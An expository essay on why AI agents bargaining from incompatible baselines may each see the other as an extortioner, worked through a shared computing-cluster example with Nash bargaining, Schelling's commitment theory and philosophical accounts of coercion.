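# Incompatible baselines as a cause of bargaining failure between AI agents

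## Bargaining problems, disagreement points and baselines

In a bargaining problem, two or more parties could all gain from any of several agreements but disagree about which one to make. Examples include wage negotiations, house sales, tariff talks and lawsuits that might settle out of court. Such talks sometimes fail even though every party would have preferred a deal, and one possible cause is that the parties compare the same offer with different things. A union may compare a wage offer with last year's wage while the employer compares it with the wage at a rival firm, so the union sees a cut and the employer sees a generous offer. A party's baseline is the outcome against which it judges whether a proposal helps, harms or extorts it. Baselines are incompatible when no available agreement gives every party at least as much as its own baseline would.

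AI agents are programs that pursue a goal on behalf of a person or a firm and choose many of the steps themselves. If two such agents bargain from incompatible baselines, and each has a policy of never giving in to extortion, each may classify the other as the extortioner, and they may end up in a conflict that neither was trying to cause.

### A shared computing cluster

Two firms share a cluster that provides 100 units of computing a year. Agent A bargains for one firm and agent B for the other. Both firms value a unit equally, so each agent's share is also its payoff. Last year A used 70 units and B used 30. The agents must now agree on this year's shares. If they reach no deal, each blocks the other's jobs and ends the year with 20 units of useful work. A takes last year's shares as its baseline, while B takes an equal split.

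The disagreement point is what each side actually gets if they reach no deal. Here it is (20, 20), with A's payoff written first. The blockade destroys the other 60 units.

An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no other outcome is better for one side without being worse for another. Giving each agent 45 units and leaving 10 idle is inefficient, because either agent could have the idle units without the other losing anything. The efficient divisions are therefore the ones that allocate all 100 units. Efficiency is a weak requirement, since a division that gives A everything also meets it.

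If A gets *x* units of the 100, B gets 100 − *x*. Both do better than in the blockade whenever *x* is between 20 and 80. A's preferred 70/30 split and B's preferred 50/50 split both fall in that range. Even 79/21, which B would surely resent, leaves B one unit better off than no deal. A bargaining failure occurs when the two sides end at the disagreement point although some deal was better for both, so every breakdown in the cluster is a bargaining failure.

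The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives the classic explanation of why two sides can fail to agree even when a wide range of deals would be better for both than no deal. Within that range, each side would take less rather than get nothing, and each knows this about the other. So for any proposed division, at least one side would have been willing to concede more, and the other side knows it. The range itself gives them no reason to stop at one point rather than the next.

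This problem differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Players in that game know what cooperation would consist of but are tempted to betray each other. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché et al., 2021) points out that much research on cooperation between machine-learning systems has used games with a single obvious cooperative outcome, whereas a bargaining problem has several efficient outcomes that the parties rank differently. A and B may therefore both be willing to cooperate and still disagree about what cooperating means.

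### The Nash bargaining solution

A fairness notion is a rule that picks one division out of the efficient ones as the right one. Stated mathematically, as a function from a bargaining problem to an outcome, it is a bargaining solution. The best known comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, reduced the situation to two ingredients, the set of payoff pairs the bargainers can reach and the pair they get without cooperation, and then laid down conditions that a solution should meet:

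- It must be efficient.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, both must gain equally. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.
- If the bargainers would choose some deal from a large set of possible deals, they must choose the same deal from any smaller set that still contains it.

Nash also treated the scale of each side's payoffs as arbitrary, so changing the units of one side's payoffs cannot change the deal. He proved that the only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point.

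For the cluster, the product is (*x* − 20)(80 − *x*), which equals 900 − (*x* − 50)² and is largest when *x* is 50. The Nash bargaining solution from (20, 20) is therefore 50/50, with a product of 30 × 30 = 900, compared with 50 × 10 = 500 for last year's division. The first two conditions give the same answer without the product. Each agent has 20 units even without a deal, and the two are in identical positions with respect to the remaining 60, so the conditions split those 30 and 30. Nash likewise concluded that bargainers who can pay each other in a common currency make equal profits on the deal.

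The Nash solution matches B's baseline of an equal split only because the blockade hurts both agents equally. It equalises gains over the disagreement point, so if a breakdown left A with 40 units and B with 20, the Nash solution would move to 60/40, while B's baseline would stay at 50/50.

A second reason for caution is that Nash's 1950 analysis covers only cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. In the cluster, A can block B's jobs without B's consent, so the 20 units apiece depend partly on what the agents choose to do to each other. The example holds that figure fixed for now. Whether a threat to block makes a demand extortion is a separate question.

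Nash's rule has a respectable alternative. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) showed that a different set of four conditions also singles out a unique solution. This rule divides the gains in proportion to the most each side could gain while the other still got its disagreement payoff. In the cluster as described, each could gain at most 60, so the rule also gives 50/50. Suppose instead that B's firm has no use for more than 50 units. Nash's rule still gives 50/50, because that division is still available and the third condition rules out any change. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the largest possible gains are now 60 for A and 30 for B, so the 60 units of surplus are split two to one and the result is 60/40. A rule that maximises the total could not choose among the efficient divisions, because they all add up to 100.

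Two well-meaning agents can therefore want different divisions because their designers chose different rules. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, meaning a difference over the principles for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. A's claim to 70 units also depends on last year's shares, which Nash's model does not include. In that model, two clusters with the same possible divisions and the same disagreement point are the same bargaining problem, whatever happened in them before. A therefore cannot argue for 70/30 within the model and has to argue that it leaves out something that matters.

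*A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem* (Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator, 1977) drops the symmetry condition and lets the final allocation depend separately on the status quo and the threat point. This approach leads to a whole class of solutions instead of a unique one, with no simple formula for the outcome.

### Three points that are easily confused

The disagreement point is a matter of fact, or at least of prediction. If A believed that a blockade would leave it with 35 units and B believed A would have only 20, better information about how the cluster behaves could in principle resolve their dispute.

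A reference point is the outcome against which an agent measures gains and losses. The agent need not believe it is entitled to that outcome. For example, a customer who is used to a discount may see its removal as a loss while accepting that the shop was never obliged to offer it.

An agent also judges proposals against its baseline, regarding itself as wronged or harmed by a proposal that leaves it below the baseline and as helped by one that leaves it above.

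Suppose that both firms have grown used to last year's shares, so that A counts gains and losses from 70 and B from 30, and that someone proposes 60/40 as a compromise. The same proposal then looks like this:

| | Against the disagreement point | Against the reference point | Against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gets 60 | 40 more than 20 | 10 less than 70 | 10 less than 70 |
| B gets 40 | 20 more than 20 | 10 more than 30 | 10 less than 50 |

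The last two columns are the same for A, as they often will be, which is probably why people treat the two ideas as one. They differ for B, which is better off than last year but still gets less than it thinks is right.

Evidence from ordinary markets shows the same separation. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, used telephone surveys to find out which price and wage changes the public considers fair. They found that people consider it fair for a firm to raise prices when its profits are under threat, but unfair to raise them to exploit a shift in demand. A customer who counts from the old price loses the same amount from the same increase in either case. The judgments differ because they depend on what the firm and the customer are each entitled to, which the size of the loss does not determine.

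The table also shows how baselines become incompatible. A's baseline gives A 70 units and B's gives B 50, a total of 120, but the cluster has only 100. However the agents divide it, they end up a net 20 units short of their baselines. B bears the whole shortfall at 70/30, A bears it at 50/50, and both fall short anywhere in between. Splitting the difference, the usual advice in a dispute, therefore gives each of them a grievance. Yet both agents do better under any division from 70/30 to 50/50 than under the blockade.

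### Commitments, and why AI agents raise the worry

Parties with incompatible baselines can still reach a deal if one of them can back down. Commitment, a restriction on one's own later choices that the other side finds credible, can remove that option. Schelling illustrated this with a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would walk away. A seller who knows this must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

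The same move works in the cluster. If A binds itself to accept no less than 70 units and B learns of this in time, B does better to take 30 than to get 20 under the blockade. If B moves first and binds itself to 50, A does better to take 50. The danger is that both will bind themselves. In Schelling's version the parties bargain by post, and a signed letter commits its writer before the other side can read it. When two letters cross, both writers are "bound to incompatible positions" and there is no sale.

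Schelling also observed that a bare number makes a poor commitment, because nothing distinguishes $2.07½ from a nearby number such as $2.02¼. A principle that yields the number makes a much stronger commitment, because a negotiator who has staked the principle on the outcome may convince the other side that he would accept stalemate rather than discredit it. "The shares we had last year" and "equal shares" are principles of this kind, so the considerations that make a baseline seem right to an agent also make it a natural point at which to refuse further concessions.

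B demands 50 units and threatens a blockade if A refuses. Measured from A's baseline, B is threatening harm to take 20 units that belong to A. A demands 70 units and makes the same threat, and measured from B's baseline, A is threatening harm to take 20 units that belong to B. Each agent has a policy of refusing extortion, roughly a demand backed by a threat to leave the target worse off than its baseline, where the threat is made only to force the target to comply. Both therefore refuse, each gets 20 units, and 60 of the 100 units are lost. A would have received 30 more units if it had accepted B's demand, and B would have received 10 more if it had accepted A's.

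People can get into this position too, but the worry is greater with AI agents because of how they are trained and deployed. Stastny and colleagues describe two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them and deploy those systems without first coordinating. Each company may choose a principle that is reasonable by itself, and the mismatch becomes apparent only when the systems meet. Schelling had already noted that a negotiator gains bargaining power from instructions that are hard to change, if the other side can see that they are. An AI agent could carry such instructions in its training or its code.

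An AI agent might be able to prove that it is bound by a commitment. Anthony DiGiovanni works on this possibility at the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that studies catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems. His *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) considers agents that can make fully credible commitments, and it lists the allocation of computing power among the things they might bargain over. In its example of failure, one agent locks in a demand for 50% of a resource and the other a demand for 70%, so each falls back on whatever it had planned to do without a deal. His *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a software version of Schelling's crossed letters, in which two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource and neither can verify what the other has done until both demands are in place.

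These thought experiments concern systems that are better able to commit than any human negotiator, and DiGiovanni's model makes large simplifications. It assumes no private information and only two agents at a time, and it doesn't explicitly account for reputation or for what human developers might do to prevent the clash. The ability to commit can also help, because an agent that can verify the other's commitments can promise to cooperate if the other does the same, which Schelling's letter-writers could not do. But a conditional promise to be fair must still specify a standard of fairness, and A and B would specify different ones.

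## What makes a demand extortion

The deadlock in the cluster arises only if each agent classifies the other's demand as extortion. An agent that never gives in to extortion needs a test to distinguish it from the ordinary demands of a trade. Nobody has found a test that works without a baseline, and A and B get opposite answers because they use different baselines.

### Why an agent cannot simply refuse every threat

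A target can benefit from committing in advance to refuse a threat. The essay *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes a blackmailer who can predict other people's choices almost perfectly. He threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless his target pays $100. Making the threat leaves him slightly worse off unless the target pays, so he would not have made it if he had predicted a refusal. A target who had committed never to pay would therefore not have been threatened. In a similar case from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, refusing means exposing the blackmailer, which harms them both. Once threatened, the target does better to pay, but he would have done better still if the blackmailer had known that he would refuse regardless of the harm to himself.

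The same logic applies in the cluster, where either agent gains 20 units from a known policy of refusing, but only if the other agent doesn't have one too.

But an agent cannot refuse everything that has the form of a threat. A shopkeeper who asks £50 for a lamp is telling the customer that he will keep the lamp otherwise, and an agent that resisted on principle could never buy anything. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Duller blackmail definitions*, gave this as his reason for wanting a definition: he hoped to design decision theories that resist blackmail but can still negotiate. (Writers in this literature often use "blackmail" for extortion of any kind, not only for threats to reveal a secret.)

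### Why payoffs do not mark the difference

When B demands 50 units, A ends up with 50 if it accepts and 20 if it refuses. Suppose instead that each firm starts with only 20 units, and B proposes pooling their machines, which would give each of them 50. Both firms' payoffs from A accepting or refusing are the same as before, but the pooling proposal is a trade that any sensible agent would take.

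The stories differ in what A would have had if B had never approached it, which A would put at 70 units in the first and 20 in the second. That amount is the one fact that separates extortion from trade. But B has already made its demand by the time A has to decide, so a complete list of the outcomes still open to A, with everyone's payoffs, leaves it out. Armstrong gave a more everyday pair of cases, in which a seller offers someone goods, or offers to sell him back goods that the seller stole from him. Each choice, to pay or not to pay, leads to the same future in both cases.

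Vladimir Nesov, who took part in the discussion of Armstrong's post, had earlier responded to this difficulty by suggesting that "blackmail" may be only a name for the feeling that one should not cooperate, and not a property of the situation. If he was right, "never give in to blackmail" is nearly empty advice, because the hard part is deciding which situations count as blackmail. People decide this by instinct, usually without noticing. The designers of an AI agent have to give it a procedure for deciding, or rely on whatever it learned in training.

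Dropping the distinction would not help, because without some idea of what would have happened anyway, refraining from harm looks the same as doing good. For example, a neighbour who did not burn down someone's house would count as having done them a favour.

### A test that starts from a default

Writers on the problem have tried to make the ordinary idea exact with a small decision tree. It has two players, a threatener and a target, and it starts from a default, which is the tree's name for a baseline. The threatener can leave the default in place or make a threat. If it makes a threat, the target either surrenders or resists. If the target resists, the threatener either carries out the threat or backs down. The situation is extortion when four conditions hold:

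- Surrender is the best outcome for the threatener. Otherwise the threat would have no point.
- Surrender is worse for the target than the default. A target that preferred surrender to the default would welcome the proposal.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the threatener than backing down, and worse than the default. The threatener's only reason to make the threat is then the hope that the target will surrender.
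- Carrying out the threat is worse for the target than the default. A shopkeeper who refuses to sell leaves the customer where he was, whereas an extortioner leaves him lower.

Nothing in these conditions concerns fairness. A boycott that wins customers decent treatment can meet all four.

For the cluster, assume that a threatener who backs down restores the default. The payoffs, with A's first, are then as follows:

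| | B demands 50; default is 70/30 | A demands 70; default is 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | (70, 30) | (50, 50) |
| Target surrenders | (50, 50) | (70, 30) |
| Threatener carries out the blockade | (20, 20) | (20, 20) |
| Threatener backs down | (70, 30) | (50, 50) |

The first case uses A's default and treats B as the threatener. If A surrenders, B gets 50 units, more than the 30 it gets at the default or the 20 it gets in the blockade. Surrendering leaves A 20 units below the default. The blockade would leave B 10 units below the default and A 50 below it. All four conditions hold, so B's demand is extortion.

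Measured against B's default, A is the threatener. A gets 70 units if B surrenders, 50 at the default, and 20 in the blockade. Surrendering leaves B 20 units below the default, and the blockade would leave each agent 30 units below it. All four conditions hold again, so A's demand is extortion.

Each agent also avoids extortion by the standard of its own default. If the default is 70/30 and A insists on 70, the default continues when B gives in, so A gains nothing and B loses nothing. The same is true if the default is 50/50 and B insists on 50.

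If a mediator chose a default between the two agents' baselines, such as 60/40, both demands would count as extortion. A's demand would take 10 units from B, B's demand would take 10 units from A, and the blockade would hurt both.

| Default | B's demand for 50 | A's demand for 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | Extortion | Not extortion |
| 60/40 | Extortion | Extortion |
| 50/50 | Not extortion | Extortion |
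| Blockade (20, 20) | Not extortion | Not extortion |

Let the default be any division of the full 100 units that leaves both agents better off than the blockade, and let *d* be A's share. A's demand is extortion whenever *d* is below 70, and B's is extortion whenever *d* is above 50, so at least one demand is extortion for every value of *d*. For neither demand to be extortion, a default that both agents prefer to the blockade would have to give A at most 50 units and B at most 30, leaving at least 20 units idle. If the blockade itself is the default, either demand would leave its target better off than the default, so the two agents are simply bargaining.

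In the discussion of Armstrong's post, Richard Kennaway thought the problem was overblown. He saw an obvious status quo in every example, the state of things before the negotiation, and thought both sides knew it. He is surely right about a stranger who turns up with stolen letters, and much of what people ordinarily call blackmail is like that. Armstrong replied that people rarely agree on the default when they have had a long relationship that changed along the way. Nesov added that the state of things may already be changing before anyone speaks, as when a landslide is heading for an uninsured house. A and B have a shared history, and last year's division applied only to last year, so the "state of things" before this year's negotiation could be a 70/30 division or a cluster that nobody has yet divided.

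### Tests that try to do without a default

Armstrong had hoped to distinguish threats from offers without using a default, but he admitted that he was having great trouble doing so. The blackmail cases above suggest that a demand may be extortion when its target would gain by being known to refuse. An ordinary sales offer doesn't meet this test, because a shopper known to refuse every offer just goes without the goods.

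Whether a demand counts as extortion then depends on what the target is known to refuse. Suppose the target is known to refuse this particular demand. Oscar Cunningham proposed a similar test, in which one side's commitment is blackmail if it makes the other side wish it had first committed to resist. Armstrong found that every example he had come up with met this definition, including plain sales, because anyone who haggles gains by being known to refuse the price on offer. Suppose the cluster has no history and A proposes 55/45. If A knew that B would refuse anything under 50, A would do better to offer 50/50, and B would gain 5 units. A's proposal therefore counts as extortion. B's counter-offer of 50/50 also counts, since A would gain by being known to refuse anything under 55.

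Suppose instead that the target is known to refuse all dealings with the other side. This version of the test doesn't count ordinary haggling as extortion, but it still depends on a default, which is now A's prediction of what B would do if B knew that demands were useless. If B would leave last year's quotas running, A would get 70 units instead of 50, so B's demand is extortion. If B would block A's jobs anyway, A would get 20 instead of 50, so the demand is a trade.

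This is still some improvement, because two agents that can inspect each other's code might be able to determine what B would do, but not what B is entitled to. However, a firm could exploit the test by building an agent that values blocking other people's jobs for its own sake. The agent's threats would then pass as offers to refrain.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on Armstrong's post, used a similar test for the clear cases: if carrying out the threat would leave the blackmailer worse off, he would not bother in a world where the target ignored such threats. Yudkowsky considered dividing the gains from trade a further unsolved problem, which might or might not turn out to be the same one. Armstrong replied that he had seen no theory that clearly separates the two.

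Contract law has produced a more developed test of this type. In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, Einer Elhauge (2016) argues that when one side obtains a contract change by threatening to stop performing, courts should ask whether it would have stopped if no threat had been possible. If a supplier's costs have risen so far that it would have stopped deliveries anyway, telling the customer is a warning, and it gives both sides a chance to agree on something better than a stoppage. If the supplier would have kept delivering, the threat is contrived, and the customer would have been better off if the supplier could not have made it. Elhauge treats this as a purely factual question that requires no separate moral standard.

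Elhauge's test is also harder to exploit. Schelling's house buyer made a bet so that he could not afford to raise his price. B could similarly sign a contract that fines it heavily if it gets less than 50 units and does not block A's jobs. Elhauge reports that Schelling counted a statement as a warning if the speaker already had an interest in carrying it out just before making it. B's statement that it will block A's jobs unless it gets at least 50 units would therefore count as a warning, because the contract already gives B that interest. Under Elhauge's test it is still a contrived threat, because B would not have signed the contract if it could not have used it to threaten A.

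Suppose that neither firm in the cluster gains anything from blocking except leverage. Both threats are then contrived, and two agents using this test would agree that they are, which the decision tree did not achieve. But if both agents refuse to yield to contrived threats, they still have no division for this year. In Elhauge's contract cases, the parties can fall back on the existing contract, because they would have carried on under it without the threat. A and B have no such contract, and "carrying on" could mean last year's quotas or a fresh start. If the cluster's software instead automatically cut both firms to 20 units whenever they had no agreement, the blockade would happen whatever anyone said. Neither agent would then be making a contrived threat, and an agent that refused only contrived threats could bargain.

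Another way to distinguish extortion from trade is to look at what compliance encourages. If someone is known to pay blackmailers, other people put effort into finding out his secrets, whereas if he is known to pay well for furniture, they make furniture. Silas Barta, another participant in the discussion of Armstrong's post, thought the difference lay in such effects on later dealings, because people who give in to blackmail expect it to shift future terms against them and people who trade generally don't.

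If A accepts 50 units this year, it can expect B to ask for 50 next year. By A's baseline, A has taught B that pressure works and will keep losing 20 units a year, while by B's baseline the two firms have settled into a fair routine. The same argument applies with the roles reversed if B accepts 30. Whether compliance invites more extortion or just continues the same arrangement depends on the baseline, so this test also relies on an unstated baseline.

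Part of the objection to yielding still holds, though. If yielding leads the other firm to spend money on better ways of blocking jobs, that money produces no computing for anyone, so both firms have reason to regret it whichever division they think is right. An agent could refuse to reward such spending without first deciding who owns the disputed 20 units. But A and B both threaten a blockade, so the objection applies to both and doesn't help settle their shares.

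In the discussion of Armstrong's post, a contributor writing as wedrifid offered another answer, which he called about two-thirds serious. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. He suggested that calling something extortion is what deciding to reject such a proposal feels like from the inside. Nesov found this account satisfactory, partly because it keeps a place for judgments of fairness.

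Cunningham's analysis of blackmail shows how the idea could work. One person holds letters that would embarrass both him and someone else, and he wants money for destroying them. Both gain if the letters stay secret, and the natural way to divide that surplus is for each to keep the benefit of his own secrecy, with no payment. Anyone who insists on at least that share is refusing blackmail. This account uses a notion of fairness in place of a default. B's proposal divides the cluster's surplus 30 and 30, while A's divides it 50 and 10, and each agent will regard the other as asking for more than its natural share.

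### Deterrence and compellence

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book on military force, Schelling draws a related distinction between two kinds of threat. Deterrence is meant to keep an adversary from starting something, while what he calls compellence is meant to make an adversary do something. They differ in who has to move first. To deter, one can lay a minefield and wait, and nothing happens unless the adversary crosses it. To compel, one usually has to begin some action, or irrevocably commit to it, and stop only when the adversary complies.

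Unlike a deterrent threat, a compellent threat needs a deadline, because otherwise the adversary can keep putting off compliance. It must also state how much is demanded, since "go back" leaves the distance unclear, while "stop where you are" does not. And the adversary must believe that complying won't bring a second demand. With a deterrent threat, he gains that assurance over time, as he stays back and comes to no harm.

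Suppose B tells A, "If you take more than 50 units, I will block your jobs." By B's baseline, this is deterrence, because A only has to refrain from taking units that belong to B. By A's baseline, the same words with the same payoffs are compellence, because A has to hand over 20 units of its own. Likewise, if A threatens to block B's jobs should B take more than 30 units, the threat is deterrence by A's baseline and compellence by B's.

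Schelling's emphasis on the first move gives the two agents something they can check, but they would only learn how the cluster's software works. If the software keeps last year's quotas until somebody changes them, A can sit still while B has to act, which makes B the one who compels. If the quotas lapse at the end of the year, the roles reverse, because A has to claim 70 units afresh while B can wait with its blockade ready. B could reasonably object that a default setting in a scheduler is a poor reason for A's firm to get 70% of the machine. Bargaining also does not require the parties to accept existing holdings. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling writes that it may "assume a status quo or ignore all rights and privileges".

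Who moves first is not always a clear test either. Schelling observes that a threat meant to stop something already under way is partly compellent, because the threatener may have to act first. If last year's quotas are still running, B's threat is mixed in this way even by B's own baseline. A threatener can also make the next move seem to be the other side's. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American warnings failed to deter the Soviet Union from installing missiles, so the United States then had to compel their removal, which it did with a naval blockade of Cuba. Once the American ships were in place they could wait, and the Soviet government had to decide whether its freighters would sail on.

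The distinction affects how hard it is to give way. A state deterred by a threat can always claim that it never meant to attack. Complying with a compellent threat is more conspicuous, and Schelling notes that the Soviet Union could hardly claim it had been about to remove its missiles anyway. If A comes down from 70 units to 50, it has visibly retreated under pressure by its own baseline, and other bargainers may draw conclusions from that. By B's baseline, A has only kept to its share, so B is likely to overlook this disadvantage to A and overestimate how readily A will accept.

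Schelling writes that the difference between deterrence and compellence "may disappear" once the two sides are fighting, because the strategies for taking, holding and recovering disputed territory may be much alike. If A and B both start blocking, each runs the same blockade and completes the same 20 units of work. An observer who saw only their actions from then on could not tell which was defending its share.

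## Which baseline? The candidates and the cases that divide them

The modern philosophical debate about baselines starts with Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969), which Kiener's encyclopedia entry, also titled *Coercion*, ranks as still the most important modern contribution. A threat is usually defined as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions need a situation to compare with, which Nozick called the baseline. As Scott Anderson observes in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* (2008), most philosophical work since Nozick has explained coercion by how the target's situation changes, and accounts of that kind typically start from a baseline. There are at least five candidates for the baseline.

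### The status quo

The status quo baseline is the outcome the target would get if the arrangement in force just before the proposal continued. Its main advantage is that both sides can usually look it up without a forecast or a moral theory. It works well when a landlord threatens to turn off the heating unless a tenant pays more than the lease says. The tenant had heating at the agreed rent yesterday, so the landlord is threatening to make things worse.

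The status quo baseline is weak because it protects whatever is in place, however it got there. If a thief stole a bicycle on Monday, the status quo on Friday is that he has it. By that baseline, an owner who threatens to call the police unless he returns it is threatening to make him worse off.

The status quo is also ambiguous, because keeping one thing the same can mean changing another. Suppose a company took in £10 million last year and paid £6 million of it in wages. Its industry is in decline, revenue has fallen to £9 million, and management wants to cut all wages by 10%. The union points to the company's long-standing policy of decent pay. Management replies that a profitable company is the normal state of affairs, and that pay falls when an industry shrinks. The cut would lower the wage bill to £5.4 million but keep it at 60% of revenue, the same share as last year, so each side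 can say that it only wants things to go on as before.

The Cuban missile crisis involved the same ambiguity. The Americans based the status quo on where the weapons had been. Cuba had no nuclear missiles before the Soviet Union sent them, so in the American view the Soviets were recklessly changing the status quo, and the demand to remove the missiles would only restore it. The Soviet government based the status quo on the practice of stationing missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. In the Soviet view, the United States was therefore threatening force to make a rival give up something that it did itself.

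The date chosen for the baseline also matters. Once the American blockade was in place and Soviet ships were on their way, the status quo was heading towards nuclear war. Almost any settlement is better than that, so a negotiator who took that moment as the baseline would have counted almost nothing as extortion. In the pay dispute, if the two sides provisionally settle on a 5% cut and management then returns to demanding 10%, the union may say that management is now threatening to take away 5% of pay that the provisional deal had preserved. A negotiator who foresees this has a reason not to make provisional concessions.

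### The expected course of events

Nozick distinguishes the course of events people would normally expect from the course morality requires. The expected-course baseline is what the target, just before the proposal, could reasonably have predicted would happen if no proposal came. If several outcomes were possible, the baseline is their probability-weighted average.

This baseline can include changes already under way, so it suits the pay cut better. If comparable firms have all cut wages by about 10%, the workers could have expected a similar cut, and management is not threatening them with anything worse. If the other firms cut by 4%, the workers have a complaint about the remaining 6 points. Evidence can help the two sides resolve that disagreement, at least when there are comparable firms.

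In the cluster example, suppose records of similar partnerships show that 60% renew last year's shares and 40% move to an equal split. A's expected share is then 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62 units, and B's is 38. Even if both agents accepted these figures, A's demand for 70 would take 8 units from B's expected share and B's demand for 50 would take 12 from A's, so both demands would be extortion.

In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day he says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beating and no slavery. If the baseline is what people expect, an agent can therefore benefit from repeating a harm until others expect it. If B blocked A's jobs every January, then after some years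 B could present a January without a blockade as a favour.

The expected-course baseline also classifies some ordinary commerce as threats. *Coercion* (2026), a handout on Nozick for an ethics course, gives the example of a shop that has sold bread for 10 lira for a year and then raises the price sharply. The customer could have expected bread at 10 lira, so by this baseline the shop is threatening to withhold it. According to the handout, the new price may be a bad or unfair offer but surely isn't a threat. The example is a response to Nozick's case of an addict whose regular dealer says he will supply the drug only if the addict beats somebody up. Nozick thought the dealer was making a threat, because the addict could have expected the usual terms.

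Nozick thus used the moral course as the baseline for the slave and the expected course for the addict. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* criticises him for shifting between frameworks. But Nozick had a rule that, where the two courses differ, the baseline is the one the recipient of the proposal prefers. The slave prefers the moral course, and the addict prefers the expected one. Kiener reports that the philosopher Daniel Lyons objected to giving the recipient's preference this role.

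Nozick's rule has a worse consequence when both sides make demands, because two agents with identical forecasts and moral views can still each regard the other as an extortioner. Suppose A and B both would have expected last year's shares to continue, and both believe that morality requires an equal split. As the recipient of B's demand, A prefers the expected course, which gives it 70 units. As the recipient of A's demand, B prefers the moral course, which gives it 50. The baselines again add up to 120 units in a cluster of 100.

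### No interaction at all

A third possible baseline is what the target would get if the two parties had nothing to do with each other. This is a natural starting point because most people have no dealings with most other people, and because leaving someone alone takes no effort, while harming them usually does. It gives sensible answers where the expected course does not. The owner is making a threat because there would be no beatings without the owner, and the shop is making an offer at either price because there would be no bread without the shop.

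The no-interaction baseline works badly for parties who already depend on each other. When firefighters strike for higher pay, the union and the city may each accuse the other of endangering the public. But if the two did not interact, the city would have no fire service and the firefighters would have no jobs. Any terms would be better than that for both sides, so by this baseline neither could ever extort the other.

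"No interaction" is hard to define when property is shared. If B's firm had never existed, A might have had the whole cluster, or there might have been no cluster, because A's firm could not have paid for it alone. If each agent assumes it would have had the whole cluster without the other firm, each has a baseline of 100 units, and any division of the 100-unit cluster leaves them a combined 100 units below their baselines.

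In a harder case, two people are in a desert, one with 10 units of food and the other with 10 units of water. Each needs at least 3 units of both to live, so both die if they do not trade. The owner of the water demands 7 units of food for 3 of water. The other person would then have 3 units of each, just enough to survive, and the owner of the water would have 7 of each. Compared with no interaction, this offer is generous, because it saves the other person's life.

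"Both die" may seem a strange baseline, since neither person would ever choose it. Nash's solution does measure gains from a breakdown that sensible bargainers would avoid, but a disagreement point need not be anyone's baseline. A more humane baseline would be that the two trade at least enough for both to live. But every swap in which each hands over between 3 and 7 units meets that baseline, including the demand for 7 units of food, so the owner of the food could not object to it. To call the demand extortion, he would need a narrower baseline, such as 5 units for 5, which he would be taking from a notion of fairness.

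### What the other side morally owes

The moral baseline is what the target would get if the other side did exactly what morality requires of it towards the target. It explains the common reaction to a rescuer who names a price. Suppose a child is drowning in a pond, her father cannot swim, and a stranger says he will pull her out for 1,000 dollars. This is an offer when measured from the status quo, in which she is drowning, or from what would have happened if the stranger had never come by. Measured from the expected course of events, it is an offer or a threat depending on whether passers-by in that place usually rescue people. Measured from the moral baseline, it is a threat if a capable swimmer has a duty to save a child when he can do so easily and safely, because the stranger is then threatening to withhold a free rescue that he owes the father.

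Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) is the best-known defence of a moralised account. Kiener calls it a "two-pronged theory". To be coercive, a proposal must be illegitimate, typically because carrying it out would wrong the target, and the target must be morally entitled to give in. Someone may damage a car to save his own arm, so a threat to his arm can coerce him into doing that. A threat to trample his flowers would also wrong him, but it can't coerce him into killing a person, because he isn't entitled to kill to save his flowers.

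Defenders of a moral baseline can point to pairs of threats that carry the same penalty and differ only in legitimacy. An employer who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" is coercing an employee, but on their view one who says "do your job or I will fire you" is not. An agent with a policy of refusing extortion might refuse on principle to obey the law if it used the status quo as its baseline, because a regulator's threat of a fine would then count as extortion. Under a moral baseline the threat would not count, because the agent has no claim to keep breaking the rules without penalty.

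Leaving rights out also has odd results. The legal scholar Robert Hale argued that property is coercive because the state enforces the owner's power to exclude others. *Are Markets Coercive?* points out that the same reasoning applies to people's rights over their own bodies, so someone who declines to donate a kidney would be coercing the patient who needs it. The paper also criticizes the libertarian reply that voluntary exchange is non-coercive by definition. That reply builds a moral judgment into the word "non-coercive", so calling markets non-coercive is no longer an independent argument for them.

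Critics make much the same complaint about moralised accounts in general, and Kiener lists their charges as redundancy, circularity and reversing the order of explanation. In the cluster, A wants to know whether B's demand is extortion so that it can decide whether to resist. Under the moral baseline, A must first work out whether B owes it 70 units, and once it has, classifying the demand as extortion gives it no further information.

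The critics propose different tests. David Zimmerman judges threats against a statistical baseline, and Serena Olsaretti asks whether the target would be unacceptably worse off, as measured by an objective list of needs. Joel Feinberg uses no baseline and considers how harmful the target finds the alternatives and how much pressure the target feels. Critics also argue that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces someone just as a robber does, even if the officer is justified.

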